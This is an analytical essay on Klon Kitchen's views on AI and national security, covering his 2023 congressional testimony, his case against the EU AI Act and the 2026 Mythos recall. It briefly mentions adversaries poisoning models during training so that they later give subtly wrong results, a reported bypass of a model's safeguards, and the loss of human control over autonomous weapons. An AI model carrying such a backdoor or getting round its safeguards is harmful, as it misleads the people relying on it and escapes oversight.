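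This skips several steps. McKinsey's estimate covers the whole world, and Kitchen gave no figure for America's share. Congress would also have to tax the gains and choose to spend the revenue on defence rather than pensions, debt or tax cuts. He also quoted McKinsey's finding that existing technology could automate activities that take up 60 to 70% of employees' time. He treated this as a gain in productivity and predicted new jobs, but did not discuss workers who lose theirs. If many people lost their jobs, the government might have to spend part of the windfall supporting them.

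Wang told the hearing that China's military spent 1 to 2% of its budget on AI and the Pentagon only 0.1 to 0.2%. If those figures are roughly right, the Pentagon could close much of the gap by moving money within its existing budget, without waiting for an AI boom.

### Cyberattacks and disinformation

Kitchen considered cyberattacks and disinformation the most acute dangers. He expected "exponential growth" in attacks, both familiar and new. AI would let attackers find and exploit weak points faster than defenders could respond, strike many targets at once with few people, and adapt when defences changed. It would also help them write convincing phishing emails and make fake videos for a particular victim. He wanted governments and companies to use AI too, to detect threats and automate their responses.

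Kitchen made his most specific forecast when Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, asked about ransomware, which criminals use to lock victims' files until they are paid. Kitchen said the war in Ukraine had held ransomware back because the Russian government had redirected many of the criminal groups towards Ukrainian and other targets. He expected a new surge if the war slowed, and he expected generative AI to make it worse because software development is one of the fields where AI adds most value, which helps criminals as much as anyone else.

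AI-assisted attacks have since risen, as he expected. Nobody can check his forecast of exponential growth, because he gave no starting figure or date. The ransomware forecast is better because he named a cause, although a surge after a ceasefire would not by itself show how much AI contributed.

Kitchen warned that anyone could now produce convincing disinformation cheaply and tailor it to each reader's beliefs. He thought this could suppress turnout, swing elections, and erode trust in government and the press. He recommended fact-checking, media literacy, better detection by platforms, and laws to promote transparency.

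Kitchen offered no evidence that synthetic media changes how people vote. Three of the statement's four endnotes cite McKinsey, and the fourth concerns European companies' objections to the EU AI Act, a law he also criticised. He cited no sources for his warnings about cyberattacks and disinformation, which take up much of the document.

When Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Kitchen answered "a simply more effective and efficient enemy". He expected AI to change supply chains and military logistics first. His answer was a useful correction at a hearing where members had brought up The Terminator and robot armies.

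### Long-term risks and human control

Kitchen ended his written statement with four longer-term challenges. AI may produce more knowledge than people can verify or interpret. It may reach correct answers without anyone understanding how. People may defer to it because it is usually right, even in situations its training did not cover. Finally, armed forces may build weapons that find and attack targets without direct human control.

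He treated these problems separately, but in a war they would make one another worse. An officer who cannot check a system's output or follow its reasoning has little basis for overruling it, and might formally approve every strike while leaving the real decision to the machine.

Kitchen called for international cooperation and clear guidelines on autonomous weapons to prevent "the loss of human control over life-and-death decisions". In 2021 he had praised a national commission for refusing to support a global ban on such weapons. Opposing a ban is compatible with wanting rules, but he did not say which decisions a person must make. Mahmoudian was clearer, telling the hearing that for lethal uses "we do not want the AI to make the decision".

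Gallagher mentioned in his opening remarks at the hearing that machines might "take power", but Kitchen's statement does not discuss AI taking over from humans or causing their extinction. Khanna said that Elon Musk had recently told him and Gallagher that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability, was five or six years away. Kitchen called a five-year timeline "aspirational". He offered no date of his own, but he expected increasingly capable models, some with abilities that nobody had trained them to have. Musk's forecast runs to 2028 or 2029, so it is too early to say who was right.

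He called these unplanned abilities "a common feature" of the new models and gave no warning about them. But they make a system harder to test, because its developers may not know what to test for, and this is a serious problem for the military uses he wanted to speed up.

He had discussed the more extreme forecasts a month earlier on The Remnant. The summary of the episode, *Part Klon, Part Machine* (Goldberg and Kitchen, 2023), jokingly calls him a "private sector sellout". According to the summary, he predicted an outcome "somewhere in the middle" between an apocalypse and a brave new world.

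At the hearing, Kitchen told Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, that AI's difficulties were "challenges that have to be managed, not solved". He thought guardrails mattered, but that America would miss its opportunity if it insisted on perfect ones before it began. That is sensible advice for logistics software, where people can notice a mistake and correct it, but much riskier for autonomous weapons, because a mistaken strike cannot be undone.

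## AI regulation, Europe and American technology companies, 2023 to 2026

Kitchen advised against waiting for perfect guardrails in American AI policy. He was harsher about Europe, where lawmakers were negotiating the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. In June 2023 he wrote "EU Risks US Vulnerabilities in Tech Race With China" for The Messenger, a news website. He returned to the subject a month later in his written statement to Congress.

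### The case against the EU AI Act

Kitchen argued, though never all in one place, that prescriptive rules make AI more expensive to develop and sell, and that the extra cost falls hardest on small companies. He also argued that allies with different rules find it harder to fight alongside one another, and that China gains when democracies slow themselves down.

Kitchen had some evidence for the first step. He cited an open letter from more than 150 European companies, which warned that such a law could drive innovative businesses abroad and lead investors to withdraw their money. The letter showed that European companies were worried too, but the signatories had an interest in lighter rules and were making a forecast. Kitchen also told Congress that the Act and other European technology laws were "already negatively impacting" American industry. That may have been true of the General Data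 Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law the EU had applied since 2018, but the AI Act was still a draft and imposed no duties on anyone.

He gave no figures for small companies. The claim is plausible, because a start-up has to pay for lawyers and documentation out of much smaller revenue. The EU has since partly accepted it. Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, noted that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler requirements for smaller firms.

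The military step is the weakest in Kitchen's argument. He reasoned that private companies develop most of the AI that armed forces will use, so allies need compatible rules for their companies, and in turn their forces, to work together. He gave no example of a European rule that had obstructed a joint operation. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Commission's original draft of 2021 already exempted military ones. NATO, to which most EU members belong, had agreed its own principles for the responsible use of military AI in 2021. A better argument, which Kitchen did not make, is that the civilian rules might affect armed forces indirectly. A company that sells the same model to banks and armies might delay its European release because of those rules, leaving European forces with an older version than the Americans have.

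In the testimony, Kitchen left China's gain mostly implicit, warning only that some partners' policies might "imperil" shared security. The Act gives Chinese companies no advantage inside Europe because, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it applies to providers anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market. China could still gain if European compliance costs were high enough to slow American research at home. He did not estimate those costs, and Beijing's own content rules had not kept Chinese laboratories from competing.

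Kitchen also objected to "data sovereignty", the European aim of keeping data under European control. He said that rules promoting data storage and processing inside the EU would favour European competitors and disrupt the exchange of data needed for cybersecurity. This objection is awkward for him because he wanted to ban TikTok on the grounds that Chinese law gave Beijing power over its parent company. American law can also compel American cloud companies to hand over data that they store abroad. Kitchen could reply that the United States is an ally with independent courts. That gives Europeans a reason to trust Washington more than Beijing, but it does not show that their concern about foreign control is a pretext for protectionism.

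EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. On 2 January 2024, Beacon Global Strategies posted an article that Kitchen had written for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. He described the Act as "little more than a tool" for exploiting American technology, and wrote that "digital sovereignty" masked a protectionist agenda. As evidence, he again cited the objections of European technology leaders. They feared that the law would hurt European companies too, which would make it a poor instrument of protectionism. The law could still have been intended as protectionist, but Kitchen offered no evidence that it was.

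Much of the article was about the Biden administration. Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, had said that a few dominant companies, nearly all American, controlled the data and computing power that AI depends on. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had warned that such companies could use that control to shut out rivals. Kitchen contrasted these remarks with speeches by Vice President Harris and Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, who had praised American leadership in technology. He called the result "paralyzing confusion" and said it had partly enabled the EU to proceed. The four officials did not really contradict one another, since a government can value an industry and still worry that too few companies control it. Kitchen's better point is that European officials could quote Tai when an American delegation complained that Brussels was singling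 out American companies.

### Europe's reasons and the delayed law

The EU's case for the Act starts with the people affected by automated decisions. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of "high-risk" uses. A job applicant rejected by a faulty system may never learn why and has little chance of proving discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the Act's approach as regulation by risk level, with a commitment to "human-centric and responsible" development. The Act also gives companies one set of rules for 27 countries, which may well cost them less than 27 national laws, a saving Kitchen did not count.

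Crum (2025) recounts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that supporters also hoped other countries would copy the Act. That would have reduced the divergence Kitchen worried about, though on European terms instead of American ones.

The strongest reply to Kitchen on competitiveness is that Europe's problems have other causes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) blamed underfunding, fragmented markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure, and warned that deregulation could sacrifice democratic safeguards without fixing any of these problems. Fattahi put AI investment in 2024 at €19 billion in the EU and $109 billion in the United States. The AI Act's first binding duties took effect in February 2025, so the Act can't have caused most of that gap, although the prospect of regulation may have deterred some investors.

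The EU has since partly retreated. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, made what Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the first formal amendments to the Act. Duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish to have technical standards and guidelines ready first. Fattahi emphasised pressure from the United States and competition from China.

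The retreat is only partial. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office gained a larger enforcement role.

Kitchen can fairly cite the delay as support for his complaint about complexity, because the EU itself set out to reduce the burden. But because of the delay, most of the high-risk rules he criticised in 2023 have never applied, and nobody will be able to measure their cost before 2028.

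### What he wants Washington to do

Kitchen objected to European rules but supported some government action, such as US restrictions on China's access to chips and cloud services. Several of his AEI articles in 2024 dealt with matters that companies cannot settle without the government. They include "The UAE's AI Dreams" (March), "America's AI Infrastructure at a Crossroads" (April) and "The US Must Secure Its Supremacy Against China in AI and Cloud Computing" (July).

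Cloud computing is the clearest case where supremacy over China may require more regulation of the kind of company Kitchen defends against Brussels. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that American cloud companies could be supplying China with the computing power it lacks, and called the shortage of oversight "a glaring gap". Closing that gap would probably require providers to find out who their customers are and what models they are training, and American technology companies would bear the cost.

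The United Arab Emirates has money and energy for data centres, but its close relations with both Washington and Beijing give it no obvious place in a policy that separates adversaries from trusted partners. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* treats the country as a test of how America should handle such partners. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced multibillion-dollar AI deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Cipher Brief reported that the American AI industry welcomed the investment, while China hawks in both parties feared that Beijing might obtain advanced chips and data through the Gulf.

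In the United States, the main obstacle is electricity. AEI's *AI Infrastructure Is a New Asset Class* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that data centres worldwide will use 1,350 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than three times as much as in 2023. Federal regulators can speed up connections to the grid, but they cannot issue permits for transmission lines or find sites for power stations. The deregulation Kitchen favours would help, but it would not provide the patient coordination between state governments that would also help.

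### "America Must Lead the AI Revolution"

Kitchen brought these ideas together in *America Must Lead the AI Revolution*, which AEI published on 12 February 2025, the day after Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Kitchen welcomed the speech as "a declaration of intent". He agreed with Vance that AI should be a pillar of economic growth and national security, and that companies should develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in the United States. He called the EU's AI Act, GDPR and Digital Services Act "monstrosities", and complained that Washington had too often stood by while European regulators tightened their control.

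Even so, he wrote that "AI governance is necessary", but that it must not sacrifice innovation, economic dynamism or strategic advantage. Almost any safety rule takes some of a company's time or money, so a strict reading of that condition would exclude nearly every rule. Kitchen presumably meant that the burden should not be excessive, but he named no rule that he would accept. He had been far more precise about Section 230 in 2020, when he specified which words Congress should delete. On AI, he did not say whether developers should have to test their models before release, who should check the results, or what should happen if a model failed.

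Kitchen disagreed with Vance, or at least warned him, on one subject, the largest technology companies. Vance distrusted them and wanted to encourage smaller ones. Kitchen praised his wish to help smaller companies, but argued that dismantling the companies that pay for America's AI infrastructure would be "the surest way to give up our technological edge".

There is a good argument for this, since training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of capital, and OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for investment and computing power. Yet both companies began as start-ups, so the models that made Americans leaders in generative AI did not come only from the giants. A remedy that stopped a cloud company from favouring its own models over a rival's could help the next such start-up without reducing the number of data centres. Kitchen did not consider measures short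 of a break-up. He also cited small companies when arguing against the EU AI Act and large ones when arguing against antitrust enforcement. The two arguments are compatible, but both support fewer restrictions on an industry that his firm advises.

The article dealt with AI's effect on workers better than his 2023 testimony had. He now called the idea that AI would make people more productive without replacing them "optimistic and politically attractive", and wrote that optimism would not shape the labour market. His modest remedy was for policymakers to encourage private investment in training, and he did not say what they should do if companies found it cheaper to automate the jobs.

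Kitchen wanted a consensus with allies "in which the US leads, and our allies benefit". He argued that export controls should target adversaries without "unnecessarily stifling cooperation with trusted partners". In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule that limited sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including NATO members such as Poland. Kitchen did not mention the rule, but his principle would exclude that sort of control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

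The administration then moved away from the other half of the principle, which concerns adversaries, when it agreed to license H200 sales to China. Officials now decide on each licence separately. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that analysts fear production for China will take manufacturing capacity from American customers.

### Advice to companies

Kitchen gave companies more practical advice in *AI and National Security*, an undated essay for the IT services company Kyndryl. He told chief executives and heads of information security that the private sector was "the front line" in protecting American AI. He described three threats: spies stealing algorithms, suppliers hiding weaknesses in hardware, and adversaries corrupting a system during training so that it later gives subtly wrong results.

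He recommended that companies first find out where their hardware comes from and which countries' laws govern their cloud providers. He also advised them to build formal relationships with the departments of Defense, State and Commerce, partly to learn about threats early. He said they should protect their training data and test models against deliberate attacks, using a risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that they should train staff and rehearse for disruptions.

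Most of this is sound, particularly the question about legal jurisdiction, which many companies would not think to ask. Kitchen insisted that hardware risks were "a daily reality" but cited no incidents. He also advised readers to hire "firms specializing in geopolitical intelligence". Beacon sells similar advice, but the essay's byline gives only his AEI post. The agency published its framework in late January 2023, a week before Beacon announced his appointment, so he was very probably working at Beacon when he wrote the essay, and readers should have been told.

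Kitchen also warned in the essay that countries which buy Chinese AI for their cities and governments come to rely on Chinese updates and support, which gives Beijing political influence over them. In 2026 America's allies discovered that they were dependent on Washington in a similar way.

### Washington intervenes over Mythos

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in early April 2026. Governments soon began using it to find security flaws in critical systems, and American officials became nervous about who else might use it that way. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for federal oversight of advanced models. The order also created a classified process for testing these models, according to Rinehart's AEI article *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026).

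Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related, publicly available model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow and that other models on the market carried the same risks.

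The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Rinehart called the new arrangement "an ad hoc licensing regime", in which companies remain nominally free to release models but must meet standards that officials devise in secret.

This was nearly the opposite of the export policy Kitchen had recommended 16 months earlier. The order cut off close allies who were using Mythos to defend their networks, while the administration was loosening limits on chips for China. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the move "baffling". Willison (2026) quotes Ball's further argument that developers earn back their costs in the few months before competitors catch up, and that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that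 the whole world will buy American AI. By that reasoning, even a few weeks' delay is expensive. The closest European precedent, the Italian privacy regulator's action against ChatGPT in 2023, closed the service for about a month in one country, whereas Washington's order took two American models away from customers everywhere.

It also strengthened the European case for digital sovereignty. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Kitchen had dismissed such talk as cover for protectionism. For some European companies it may still be a cover, but European governments can now cite an actual interruption.

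A harder question for Kitchen is what kind of AI governance he thinks necessary. Just Security notes that in January 2025 President Trump revoked a Biden-era order under which the Commerce Department was to collect developers' safety test results, and argues that such tools could have revealed risks like those of Mythos. Three weeks after the revocation, Kitchen praised the administration's deregulatory approach. The reporting scheme might not have prevented the confrontation, since it gave officials information but no clear procedure for acting on it. Still, with a published rule, Anthropic would have known in advance what could lead to a recall. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the order arrived. Companies that want predictability may come to prefer a law to the commerce secretary's discretion.

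A second dispute bears on Kitchen's hope for "deep, but voluntary, collaborations" between government and industry. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration designated the company a "supply chain risk". *Beware the Rise of the 'Pentagon-Silicon Complex'* (Wright, 2026) reported that a federal court upheld the designation around the end of September, although the wider legal battle continues. Kitchen criticised Google's employees in 2018 for resisting military work, so he might side with the Pentagon. But he also said in 2021 that companies should cooperate by choice, and a company has little choice if the government punishes it for declining.

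Kitchen does not appear to have commented publicly on either dispute, on the H200 sales or on the AI bills in Congress. AEI published Rinehart's criticism of the Commerce Department, but this does not show whether Kitchen shares it.
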